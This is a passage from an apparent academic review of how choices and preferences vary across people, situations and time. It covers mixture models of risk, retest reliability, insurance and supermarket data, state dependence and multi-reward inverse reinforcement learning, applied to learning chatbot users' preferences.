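When Harrison and Rutström fitted prospect theory alone to every choice, a one-dollar loss weighed 1.4 times as much as a one-dollar gain. In their mixture model, where prospect theory explained only some of the choices, the loss weighed 5.8 times as much. The distortion of probabilities also grew, with people treating a 10% chance like one of about 17% and a 90% chance like one of about 77%. The estimated share of choices that a theory explains therefore depends on how extreme a version of the theory the model fits.

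Harrison and Rutström let the same person follow expected utility theory on one question and prospect theory on the next, rather than sorting people into types. They cite evidence that choices follow expected utility theory more closely for some kinds of lottery than for others. That is a good reason to allow switching, but the estimate of 0.55 doesn't show that anyone switched. A choice-level mixture doesn't take into account which choices came from the same person, so it would give the same estimate if 55% of people always followed expected utility theory and 45% always followed prospect theory. Harrison and Rutström accounted for repeated choices by the same person when they calculated the margin of error, but not when they estimated the share.

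Their data contain some evidence that people differ. When they let π depend on sex, age and other recorded characteristics, men were much more likely than women to choose in line with expected utility theory. But each person saw only one of the three framings, so the experiment cannot show whether a person's choices fit a different theory when gains become losses. It separates recorded differences between people from everything else, but leaves context dependence, interactions and choice noise mixed together.

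### One theory per person

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) fitted a person-level mixture model to three experiments with real gains and losses, two in Zurich and one in Beijing. In all three, about 80% of people distorted probabilities in the way prospect theory predicts. The other 20% barely distorted them and came close to maximising the expected amount of money. The model assigned people to one type or the other with probabilities close to one.

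The samples contained 179, 118 and 151 people, who gave an average of 50, 40 and 28 answers each. In the *Supplement to "Risk and Rationality"*, Bruhin and colleagues calculate these probabilities from each type's share and the person's answers, as in the latent class models described earlier. The model also gives each person separate noise levels for gains and losses, which makes it less likely to misclassify a careless person as one with unusual tastes.

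*Mixture models of choice under risk* (Conte, Hey and Moffatt, 2009) used far more data on each person. At the University of York, 53 students answered the same 100 questions on five days over two weeks. At most one of each student's 500 choices was played for real money, with prizes of up to £150. The alternative to expected utility was rank-dependent expected utility, which distorts probabilities as prospect theory does but has no reference point. Conte and colleagues also let risk aversion vary between people of the same type. They estimated that 80% of the population belonged to the rank-dependent group, with a 95% interval from 69% to 91%. The sorting was again nearly perfect, except for one student whom they call "apparently very confused".

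| | Harrison and Rutström | Bruhin and colleagues | Conte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 158 | 448 in three samples | 53 |
| Answers per person | about 59 | 28 to 50 on average | 500 |
| What the share counts | choices | people | people |
| Share near expected utility | 55% | about 20% | 20% |

The 55% from Florida is a share of choices, while the 20% figures from Zurich and York are shares of people, so they do not show that Florida has more expected-utility maximisers. The Zurich and York groups also behave differently from each other. Members of the group in *Risk and Rationality* would value an even chance of £0 or £150 at close to its average of £75. A person with the average risk aversion that Conte and colleagues estimate for their expected-utility group would value it at about £37.

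The boundaries of the groups also vary. Conte and colleagues note that their rank-dependent group includes some people who hardly distort probabilities at all, so fewer than 80% actually depart from expected utility. The group's estimated share also changed with the formula used for utility and probability weighting. When Bruhin and colleagues fitted three types to men and women separately, they put 18% of men and 24% of women in the expected-utility group. On their scale, where 1 means no loss of sensitivity to probability, the men in this group scored 0.96 for gains and the women only 0.78. The women's share was higher partly because their group was defined more loosely.

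### What clean sorting shows

The near-perfect sorting does not prove that the types are real and lasting, because much of it comes from the number of answers. Suppose each answer is, on average, 2% more probable under one theory than under the other. After 60 answers the odds in favour of the better theory have grown by a factor of about 3, and after 500 by a factor of about 20,000. The model also assumes that a person keeps one theory throughout. If someone follows one theory on three days and the other on two, the model will still assign that person to a single type, and with high probability if the theory followed on three days fits the answers better overall.

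As fitted, both person-level models separate differences between people from the remaining variation, which enters the models as noise. Conte and colleagues mention an alternative in which each person keeps one theory but draws a new level of risk aversion and a new distortion of probabilities for every question. They give its likelihood but do not report fitting it.

The York experiment collected 100 answers from each person on each day, so a more detailed analysis could estimate each person's tastes separately by day and measure how much they change. The printed list of questions also contains a few duplicates, such as the first two, which would serve as replicates within a day. The design therefore makes it possible to separate differences between people, differences between days and noise in individual choices. An analyst could not tell what about a day matters, because the experimenters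 changed only the order of the questions.

Testing the same people again gives better evidence that types last. Bruhin and Fehr fitted a mixture model to choices that affected other people's payoffs. They found three types, and people stayed in the same type over time. Knowing a person's type substantially improved predictions of their behavior in other games. Adding separate estimates of each individual's tastes improved those predictions little or not at all. A type that carries over to a new game is unlikely to be only an accident of one session or one set of questions.

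### Risk preferences measured again

Psychologists usually check whether a preference lasts by calculating a *retest correlation*, the correlation between people's scores on the same measure at two different times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position, and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures*, the usual interval is one or two weeks, and a correlation of 0.8 counts as evidence that a measure is reliable.

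Group averages reveal little about whether individuals' preferences are stable. In a laboratory experiment with two sessions, *Temporal stability of risk preference measures* found that risk preferences were remarkably stable in the aggregate but unstable in individuals. This can happen if about as many people become more cautious as become less cautious.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, gave about 1,500 people 39 measures of risk taking, which were either tasks, such as lotteries, or questions about attitudes or past behaviour. They described the results with one general factor, a willingness to take risks that shows up across many measures, and seven specific factors for areas such as health, traffic, work and monetary lotteries. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures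 Used to Capture Individual Differences* reports that the general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance. Among the roughly 100 people retested after six months, the general factor had a retest correlation of 0.85, higher than those of the individual behavioural tasks.

This design measures each person's risk taking in many ways, through both behavior and self-report. The general factor corresponds roughly to the person term. The specific factors resemble person-by-context interactions, as when someone drives recklessly but keeps all her savings in the bank. Because the analysis uses correlations, it ignores any effect of a measure that is the same for everyone. The second session shows which differences last for six months, but it can't show whether the rest come from noise or passing influences.

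Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 long-running studies that had measured risk preference in 579,114 respondents. They calculated 74,264 retest correlations for 358 measures. The main difficulty in combining them is that a correlation over six months is not comparable with one over ten years. Their model deals with this by describing the correlation after t years as

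$$r(t) = R\,\big[1 - C\,(1 - s^{t})\big]$$

where R is reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. C is the proportion of the reliable part that can change over time, and s is how much of the changeable part persists from one year to the next.

Random error lowers the correlation by the same amount at every interval, whereas gradual change lowers it more as time passes. With invented values of 0.6 for R, 0.3 for C and 0.8 for s, the correlation would be 0.56 after one year and 0.48 after five, and would level off at 0.42. If nothing changed, a measure with a reliability of 0.25 would have a correlation of 0.25 at every interval.

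| Type of measure | Example | Estimated reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Frequency | Alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Behavioural | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 |

The figure for frequency is an average over very different habits, with a reliability of 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for ethical risks. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-reports of attitudes and habits were about as stable as major personality traits or somewhat less stable, and that behavioural tasks were considerably less stable than those traits.

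The interval between tests accounted for 5.2% of the variation in retest correlations for propensity, 6.9% for frequency and 2.6% for behavioural tasks. Correlations for the tasks were low and depended little on the interval, which is what random error would produce. The evidence for tasks is more limited, because few studies repeated them and those that did usually used shorter intervals.

### Reasons for a low retest correlation

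A low retest correlation can occur even when tastes don't depend on the situation. In the earlier example, half the users pick the short answer 90% of the time and half pick it 30% of the time. If these probabilities never change, one choice in each of two sessions gives a retest correlation of only 0.375. Averaging ten independent choices in each session would raise it to 0.86.

Asking more questions helps less if people also change between sessions. In the version where the variance was 0.09 between people, 0.05 between situations and 0.10 from noise, the correlation again starts at 0.375, but adding questions cannot raise it above 0.64.

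| Answers averaged in each session | Noise only within people | Situation and noise within people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.64 |

A researcher who wants to know why a correlation is low should collect more answers per session and see where the correlation stops rising. The model used by Bagaïni and colleagues can't show why, because it counts a mood that lasts an afternoon as random error when the sessions are months apart.

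Their data are hard to explain by noise alone. Most of the behavioural measures combine many trials, whereas most propensity and frequency measures consist of a single question. If trial-to-trial noise were the only problem, averaging should have given the tasks an advantage. People might instead approach a task differently each time they do it, or they might differ too little from one another on it. A correlation depends on how large the differences between people are relative to the total variation, so it is low when people are nearly alike, even if each person is fairly consistent. Smokers and non-smokers differ a great deal every week, which raises the correlation for smoking.

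Someone who calls herself a risk taker in a self-report has presumably thought of many occasions, so her one answer may already be a kind of average, which would reduce noise. She may also remember how she answered last time. And she may be describing something different from what the tasks measure. Bagaïni and colleagues found low agreement between different measures of risk preference, and doubt that they capture the same thing.

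High retest correlations can mislead too. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) explains that many tasks classify random choices as risk seeking. Someone who always answers carelessly would then get a stable score for liking risk, although the lasting difference between them and other people would be in how randomly they choose.

### Giving a kidney to the same patient twice

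People sometimes change their moral choices when asked the same question again, though these choices might be expected to be steadier than choices between gambles because people often regard their moral views as part of who they are. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, depending on the study.

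Participants changed their answers more often when they took longer to respond and found the decision more difficult. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern without any change in values, because noise is most likely to change a choice when the rewards are close. But people are also most likely to construct an answer on the spot when a question is difficult, so the pattern fits both explanations.

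The design separates a person's usual answer to each question from what varies between sessions, but it doesn't separate passing moods from random noise in their choices, because each question appears only once per session. An analyst could still look for sessions in which a person's answers to many questions shifted in the same direction, for example because they gave more weight than usual to a patient's age. Independent noise would rarely produce such a shift.

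Boerstler and colleagues were concerned with systems that learn moral preferences from surveys. Asking each question once cannot show which answers a person would give again. If a hospital trained a system on one session, the system might treat a participant's hesitant choice between two patients as a firm principle. Recording which answers the participant changed when asked again would at least show where the system should be less confident.

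### People and their everyday behaviour

None of these retests deliberately changed the situation. A long dispute about whether traits exist has led personality psychologists to study situations more closely. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Mischel argued that people's behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to their behaviour in another. Defenders of traits replied that people's average behaviour is much more consistent.

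Fleeson (2001), in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, found support for both differences between people and differences between situations. Participants in three studies reported several times a day, for weeks, how they were behaving, for instance how talkative or hard-working they were. A typical person showed nearly every level of every trait at some point. Yet people's averages were almost perfectly stable from one part of the study to another.

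This can happen because averaging cancels out most of the changes within a person. Suppose two thirds of the variance is within people and one third is between them. Two random reports by the same person will have a correlation of 0.33, but two averages of 30 reports each will have a correlation of 0.94. A company that looked at one evening's choices would learn little about Ben's usual taste, while one that averaged his choices over a month would know it well but miss how often he departs from it.

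This comparison separates differences between people from the combined effects of context dependence, interactions and noise. Even the stable averages may partly reflect situations, because people choose many of the situations they are in. A student who goes to a party every night will have a high average for talkativeness partly because of the parties.

Fleeson also found that how much a person's behaviour varied was a stable characteristic of that person. For extraversion, it reflected how strongly the person reacted to relevant cues in the situation. Some people, for example, may become much livelier in company, while others hardly change. This begins to separate the interaction between person and situation from noise, because an unpredictable person may vary as much as a responsive one, but only the responsive person's behaviour follows the cues.

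### Stable if–then patterns

Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) tested for such interactions directly in *Intraindividual Stability in the Organization and Patterning of Behavior*. Over several weeks, observers at a summer camp recorded children's behaviour, such as verbal aggression and compliance, in five kinds of encounter: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

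An invented example with two children and two kinds of encounter shows the method. Both children respond with verbal aggression 35% of the time on average, a little more than the typical child.

| Rate of verbal aggression | Teased by another child | Warned by an adult | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical child | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| First child | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Second child | 30% | 40% | 35% |

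Shoda and colleagues first subtracted children's typical rate for each kind of encounter. This leaves the first child 20 points above the norm when teased and 10 points below it when warned. The second child has the reverse pattern. Each child averages 5 points above the norm, which is the person term. The remaining 15 points in either direction are the interaction plus noise.

They then split each child's observations into two sets and correlated the child's pattern across situations in one set with the pattern in the other. A tendency to be more aggressive than others by a similar amount in every situation would not contribute to this correlation, and neither would noise if the two sets are independent. A positive correlation therefore points to an interaction between child and situation that recurs. They found reliable patterns of this kind, including for verbal aggression. For example,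 a child might regularly be more aggressive than others when teased and less aggressive than others when warned.

This is the most complete of the designs described here. Averages over children give the shared context term, a child's overall level gives the person term, the recurring pattern gives the person-by-context interaction, and the disagreement between the two sets of observations roughly indicates the noise. Unlike in everyday diaries, a child who is often teased doesn't count as more aggressive for that reason, because the comparison is with other children who were teased.

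However, nobody assigned the encounters at random, and two encounters with the same label can differ. If one boy always teases the first child and a different boy teases the second, the children's patterns might partly reflect those relationships and might change at another camp. The camp was also for children with behavioural problems, and reacting to adults and other children is different from choosing between chatbot answers. The study shows that interactions between person and situation can be stable, but it does not measure how large they are in preference data.

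Shoda and colleagues described stable patterns of the form "if this happens, then the child does that." Ben's taste for answer length could have the same form, with Ben wanting long answers when he is studying and short ones when he is at work. He moves between the two situations every day, but the rule might stay the same for years and distinguish him from Ana as reliably as a fixed taste would. So when a taste is broken down into five terms, the interaction term can be as lasting as the person term.

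Differences between people and differences between situations are therefore not always competing explanations. Learning Ben's rule takes several observations of him in each situation. If he chose a long answer once, on one evening of studying, he could have been following a rule, in a certain mood or choosing by accident, and 500 more of his choices at work would not show which.

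## Insurance and shopping records of the same people

Insurers and supermarkets record the same people's choices for years, and those choices involve real money. The records also include changes of situation that would be hard to arrange in an experiment, such as when a household insures a car and then a house, or an employee chooses a health plan one day and a pension fund the next. But researchers don't control the design. People choose many of the situations they are recorded in, as in world D, where the prompt only indicated who was asking. The options also differ between situations, so a person who takes more risk in one than in another may just be responding to the prices.

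### Car and home deductibles

Most car and home policies have a deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. Suppose a household has a 5% chance each year of a claim on its car and the same chance of a claim on its house. On either policy, it can pay $20 a year to lower the deductible from $500 to $250, which saves it an average of $12.50 a year on claims. Paying makes sense only if the household dislikes risk enough to give up an average of $7.50 a year for more certainty. If it pays for the house but refuses the same terms for the car, no single degree of risk aversion fits both choices.

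In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) tested whether real households showed the same risk preferences when choosing car and home deductibles. They assumed that households know their chances of a claim and maximise expected utility, and that claims occur at random at a rate specific to each household and type of cover. They rejected the hypothesis of stable risk preferences, and reached the same result under several alternative assumptions. Many households seemed more averse to risk when insuring their homes than their cars. Because many households differed in the same direction, the results suggest a shared context term.

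The test depends heavily on what households believe about their chances of a claim. If the household in the example thinks it has a 10% chance of a claim on the house and a 5% chance of one on the car, it will expect the lower deductible to save $25 a year on the house and only $12.50 on the car. Even someone indifferent to risk would then pay the $20 for the house and refuse it for the car. An analyst who assigned the household the correct 5% for both would mistake its wrong belief about the house for a change in taste.

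The 2011 result rules out one degree of risk aversion combined with correct beliefs, but a household could still have more complex preferences that stay the same for its car and its house. It might, for example, distort probabilities in a stable way, as prospect theory predicts. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) therefore assumed that each household's preferences were the same for three lines of insurance, allowed for several departures from expected utility, and calculated the range of preferences that could explain the household's choices.

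Researchers can separate beliefs from tastes by looking at how people choose among many levels of cover. Someone who thinks she has a 10% chance of making a claim would pay about $1 to remove the last $10 of a deductible, almost regardless of her risk aversion, because so little money is at stake. The more risk-averse she is, the more she would pay above the average saving to avoid a loss of thousands of dollars. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows how to separate risk from risk preferences using only menu choices, without claims data or the assumption that people's expectations are correct.

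### Six choices by 12,752 employees

Alcoa, an American aluminium producer, introduced new benefits in 2004, and many of its employees had to make fresh choices. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, compared six decisions by each of 12,752 employees. Five were about health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance. The sixth was how much of their contributions to a 401(k), an American workplace pension account, to put into the two safest funds. The options for each decision differed almost entirely in financial risk, so the researchers could rank them from riskiest to safest. The riskiest health plan, for example, had a $3,000 deductible for families, and its premiums were on average about $1,000 a year lower than those of the safest plan.

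Einav and colleagues asked whether employees who took more risk than their coworkers in one domain also did so in the others. Because they compared ranks, any shift that affected everyone equally did not change the results.

| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 |
| Health and dental | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
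| 401(k) and any insurance choice | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.19 |

Even perfectly stable tastes could produce a correlation as low as the average of 0.19. Suppose each person's rank in risk aversion is the same in two domains. In one, the safe option is so cheap that 90% of people choose it, and in the other it is so expensive that only the most cautious 10% do. The correlation between the two choices is then 0.11.

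Einav and colleagues therefore compared how well employees' other choices and demographic characteristics, such as age, sex and wage, predicted each choice. The other five choices explained 23% of the variation in health plans, while demographics explained 4%. For pension investments, the insurance choices explained only 0.4% of the variation, while demographics explained 4%.

### How many employees were consistent

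A second analysis estimated the share of employees whose choices could all come from one degree of risk aversion. In the model, employee i in domain d values an option j at

$$v_{ij} = E\big[u_i(w_i - \lambda_d\, o_j - p_j)\big]$$

where w is wealth, o the uncertain cost left for the employee to pay, p the premium and u the employee's utility function. The number λ_d is the same for everyone in the domain. At 1, employees judge their costs correctly, and below 1 they act as if the costs were lower than they are. Each choice then implies a range of risk aversion for the employee, and Einav and colleagues counted an employee as consistent if all the ranges overlapped.

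They searched for the values of λ that made as many employees as possible consistent. At best, just over 30% were consistent across all six domains, and 38% across the five insurance domains. With every λ fixed at 1, the share for all six fell to 5.3% according to the paper's text, or 8% according to its results table. Letting only the λ for pensions vary brought it back to 28%, so most of the shift that employees shared was between insurance and investing.

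In the five-term breakdown, λ_d absorbs the shared context term. The 2011 study of deductibles required a household's level of risk aversion to stay the same, while the main estimate here requires only that employees keep a similar position relative to one another. The two sets of results are compatible because people can all be more cautious about their homes than their cars and still keep their ranks.

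About 26% of employees chose the safest option in all five insurance domains. They count as consistent whatever the values of λ, because a sufficiently cautious person would make those choices at any prices. If the choices were unrelated, we would expect only about 11% to choose the safest option in all five, which is the product of the shares that chose it in each domain. Only 5% of employees also chose the safest pension option, close to the 4% we would expect if pension choices were unrelated to insurance choices.

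### Beliefs, inertia and similar stakes

Beliefs can make people's choices look more or less consistent across domains than their taste for risk really is. A pessimist who expects to fall ill will buy more health, drug and disability insurance, which looks like a general dislike of risk. Someone who worries about illness but trusts the stock market will look inconsistent even if her taste for risk is the same in both domains. Einav and colleagues added each employee's predicted and actual later claims to the analysis as rough measures of what the employee expected. In ordinary regressions, the average correlation fell only from 0.19 to 0.16. Expected claims therefore seem to explain little of the common component, though people's beliefs may differ from both measures.

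Inertia is a tendency to leave an earlier choice in place. If an employee chose a pension fund at 25 and a health plan at 45, the two choices could differ because of the twenty years between them as well as because of the domain. The new benefits reduced this problem for insurance, but the pension options had not changed. To check, the researchers looked only at employees with less than two years at the company, who must have made all six choices recently, and found about the same average correlation. Old decisions therefore probably don't explain why pension choices were so different.

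Inertia has a much larger effect on comparisons over time. The correlation between employees' choices in 2004 and 2005, when the health plans stayed the same, was between 0.85 and 0.9. Between 2003 and 2004, when the company replaced its plans, it was 0.20. The lower figure is a fairer measure of how stable tastes for risk are, though still imperfect, because the old and new plans limited costs in different ways. It is no higher than many of the correlations between different kinds of insurance in the same year.

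There is some doubt about how lasting the common component is, because employees made all five insurance choices on one worksheet during one enrolment period. Einav and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the format and timing could not differ between domains. But a frightening diagnosis in the family that month, or a habit of ticking the most generous box, could push all five choices the same way. Most of the sample's choices therefore come from one occasion, much like answers to a survey completed in a single sitting.

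Contexts can also be alike in the size of their stakes. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles on three property policies with the limits they chose on two liability policies. Households kept their ranking in willingness to bear risk across choices with stakes of similar size, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. These findings and the Alcoa results give good reason to apply an estimate of someone's taste from one situation only to similar situations.

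### Two reasons for buying the same brand again

Employees may keep the same health plan because they have a lasting taste for it, or because choosing it once made them more likely to stay. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), James Heckman called the second case true state dependence. If the model leaves out lasting differences between people, such as their tastes, the past choice can seem to affect the later one when it doesn't, which Heckman called spurious state dependence. He was writing about employment, where people who worked last year are more likely to work this year, but the same problem arises with shopping.

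Two hypothetical populations buy coffee every week, choosing between brands A and B. In the first, half the shoppers buy brand A 80% of the time and half buy it 20% of the time, whatever they bought before. In the second, all shoppers are alike, and each has a 68% chance of buying last week's brand again. In both populations, the brands sell equally well and 68% of purchases repeat the previous one. Telling the populations apart therefore takes three purchases per person.

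| Last two purchases, older one first | Chance of A next: lasting tastes | Chance of A next: habit |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 76% | 68% |
| B, A | 50% | 68% |
| A, B | 50% | 32% |
| B, B | 24% | 32% |

With lasting tastes, each purchase is equally good evidence about the shopper, so only the number of earlier purchases of A matters, whereas with this kind of habit only the most recent purchase does. A model that ignored differences between shoppers would attribute the 68% to habit in both populations.

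The distinction affects what a shop should do. If a promotion persuaded everyone to buy A for one week, A's share in the first population would return to 50% the next week. In the second population, it would be 68% the next week and 56% the week after. The distinction matters to a chatbot company for the same reason. If Ben's past choices affect his tastes, a week of long answers might make him want more of them, and the company would be partly creating the preference it was trying to learn.

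The order of a shopper's purchases does not always reveal whether she has formed a habit. Heckman used draws from urns to explain his distinction, and one kind of urn illustrates the problem. Each shopper starts with one ticket for brand A and one for brand B. She draws a ticket, buys that brand, and puts the ticket back with another for the same brand. After one purchase of A, her chance of buying it again is 2/3, and after two it is 3/4. Everybody starts out alike, so this is true state dependence. But if each person's chance of buying A never changed, and these chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across people, every sequence of purchases would be exactly as likely as it is with the urn. The sequence A, B, A, for example, has a probability of 1/12 in both cases. Even endless records of these purchases could not distinguish the two. The researcher needs something from outside the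 shopper, such as a price cut, that changes one purchase without changing her underlying taste.

### Ketchup, margarine and orange juice

Michael Keane's 1997 paper *Modeling Heterogeneity and State Dependence in Consumer Choice Behavior* used supermarket scanner records of households buying ketchup. Keane fitted a series of models that allowed increasingly flexible differences between households, including tastes that could persist for a while and then fade. If past purchases had only reflected tastes that simpler models left out, their estimated effect on later choices should have disappeared. The effect shrank as the models improved, but it did not disappear.

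This method can reject a particular explanation based on tastes, though a sceptic can always propose a more complicated one. In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (2010), Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi addressed the problem more directly, using purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. They modelled differences between households as a mixture of several normal distributions, which can represent a population with a few distinct groups as well as one with a single average taste.

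They then shuffled the order of each household's purchases and fitted the model again. Shuffling leaves a household's favourite brand unchanged but removes any effect of one purchase on the next. A habit that still appears in the shuffled data therefore reflects lasting tastes rather than state dependence. With the flexible mixture, the apparent habit essentially disappeared after shuffling. This is good evidence that lasting tastes did not produce it, although the test would miss the kind of habit in the urn, where order makes no difference.

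Temporary tastes could still have produced the pattern. A family that wants a certain juice for a month will buy it several times in a row, and shuffling would hide that as well. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi used discounts to check this. A discounted purchase is weaker evidence of a temporary taste than a full-price one, so if temporary tastes explain repeat purchases, people should be less likely to repeat a discounted purchase, whereas a habit should form either way. The evidence did not favour temporary tastes. The researchers also considered whether shoppers stick with a brand to avoid searching the shelf or because they are still learning about quality, and concluded that a change in preference after buying, a form of loyalty, fitted the data better.

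Loyalty to a margarine brand is within-person context dependence where the context is the person's own history. A reward learner can include the last purchase or the last answer as an input, but it also needs a term for the person. Without that term, the estimated effect of the last choice will include the effect of lasting tastes, and the learner will overestimate how much it can influence people.

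### When tastes change over time

*Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) gives this problem a general mathematical form. Each person has a utility function in every period, and it may stay fixed, drift slowly at random or be drawn afresh each time. Past choices help to predict later ones because they carry information about tastes, even if they have no influence on later choices. The paper derives the limits that the model places on the data.

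One of their conditions compares people who chose the same product from different shelves. Suppose 60% of shoppers buy A when the shelf has only A and B, and 60% still buy it when the shop adds C. Anyone who picks A from the larger shelf would also pick it from the smaller one, so the two groups must contain the same people, apart from ties. If the shop offers both groups the same choice the following week, the same proportion of each should choose A. A difference would be evidence against the model, and could arise if seeing C changed what people wanted later.

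Another condition uses lotteries. Shoppers choose a brand, but a coin toss decides whether they receive their choice or B. Someone who prefers A to B should still ask for A, since the coin can only replace it with B. Among those who ask for A, only the coin determines who receives it. If they have the lasting tastes in the earlier table, 68% will choose A next time, whichever brand they received. If they have the habit, 68% of those who received A will choose it next time, compared with 32% of those who received B. Under the model of changing tastes, both groups must choose A at the same rate, so a gap reveals an effect of consumption itself. Supermarkets don't run such lotteries, but a company could easily run one with chatbot answers.

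### Shoppers who were also experimental subjects

In all of these models, a choice comes from some preference, even if the preference changes. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely a person's choices fit any single preference, and whether people who are consistent in one setting are consistent in another.

The researchers obtained records from a Chinese supermarket chain with more than 400 stores and selected 6,144 customers who had bought meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. Of these, 1,055 took part in an experiment with 22 rounds. In each round, each participant divided 100 tokens between two accounts that converted tokens to cash at different rates. Participants knew that only one account, picked at random with equal chances, would pay out.

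Both datasets allow the same test. A person is inconsistent if her purchases imply that she prefers each of two baskets to the other, as with the tea and coffee buyers discussed earlier. The test also detects longer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If there are no contradictions of either kind, some ordinary utility function can explain all her choices. The main score measures how serious the contradictions are. Suppose a shopper spends 100 yuan on one basket when a second would have cost 95, and later spends 100 on the second when the first would have cost 90. If we count a basket as rejected only when it was more than 5% cheaper than the one she bought, the first comparison no longer counts and the contradiction disappears. Her score is therefore 0.95, while a perfectly consistent shopper would score 1.

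Chen and colleagues found no correlation between people's consistency scores in the supermarket and in the experiment. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made choices about risk, about sharing money with others and about food, and their scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated. Risky choices in an experiment were therefore more closely related to food choices in an experiment than to supermarket shopping, which suggests that the setting mattered more than the subject of the choice.

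Chen and colleagues also compared consistency scores within the supermarket data, using 822 customers' scores for meat, vegetables, fruit and snacks, and 938 customers' scores for different periods between 2018 and 2021. The correlations were generally low, though they rose when the researchers made stronger assumptions about the form of people's preferences. Unstable scores limit how strongly two measures can correlate. If 20% of the variance in supermarket scores and 60% of the variance in experimental scores were stable, the correlation between them could not exceed 0.35, even if both reflected the same ability.

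Some of the instability may come from how the researchers measured prices. For each shopper and month, they divided what the meat would have cost at shelf prices by its weight. Someone who buys pork at 30 yuan a kilogram in May and beef at 80 in June will seem to face a steep rise in the price of meat, even if no shelf price has changed. The method avoids assuming that every customer faces the same prices, but it can make a change in a shopper's preferences look like a change in price.

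The supermarket score also covers two years of a household's purchases, while the experiment covers 22 similar decisions. A family that cooks more meat for the new year holiday and less in summer may follow the same rule every year and still make purchases that no single preference for meat and vegetables can explain. Chen and colleagues found that supermarket choices were more random than experimental ones, and that the consistency of supermarket choices varied with the season, the time of day, discounts and the customer's shopping experience. Comparing a shopper's choices in the same month of different years would help separate a yearly pattern from noise.

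## Inverse reinforcement learning with several reward functions

A purchase is a single choice, but much of what people do consists of many small actions, each taken partly for the sake of what follows. A driver may move into the left lane, for example, to prepare to overtake a truck half a kilometre ahead. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from sequences of actions like these and searches for a reward function that would explain them. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program is given the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

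The data are *trajectories*, each of which lists the states someone passed through and the action they took in each. For a driver, the state might be the positions of nearby cars, and the actions might be steering left, steering right and staying in lane. Many methods describe the reward of an action as a weighted sum of features such as speed and collisions, written θ′φ(s, a). The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to:

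$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \theta'\phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\theta(s')$$

Here T gives the probability of each next state s′, V_θ(s′) is the value of being there, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The person then chooses action a with probability

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

where β sets how consistently the person picks the better action. This is the logit model again, except that the reward of each option now includes its expected consequences.

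Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, because many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review). A program that encounters each feature as often as an expert does can therefore imitate the expert without finding the expert's weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) give the example of a path across a small grid that reaches its goal without touching a puddle. The walker may dislike puddles, or may have taken one of many equally short routes by chance. Their method picks the weights that make the observed path most probable, which implies that the walker avoided the puddles on purpose.

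### Sorting trajectories by reward

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues wanted to learn from trajectories produced under several rewards, without labels showing which reward produced each trajectory. They used expectation–maximisation, a general method for fitting models when some labels are missing. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, K. The program picks random starting values for each cluster's reward weights θ_j and its share ρ_j of the data, then repeats two steps.

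The first step computes the probability z_ij that trajectory ξ_i belongs to cluster j:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\in \xi_i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \rho_l \prod_{(s,a)\in \xi_i} \pi_{\theta_l}(a \mid s)}$$

The second step updates the share of each cluster and refits its reward to all N trajectories, counting each one in proportion to its probability of belonging to the cluster:

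$$\rho_j \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{ij}, \qquad \theta_j \leftarrow \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{ij} \sum_{(s,a)\in \xi_i} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

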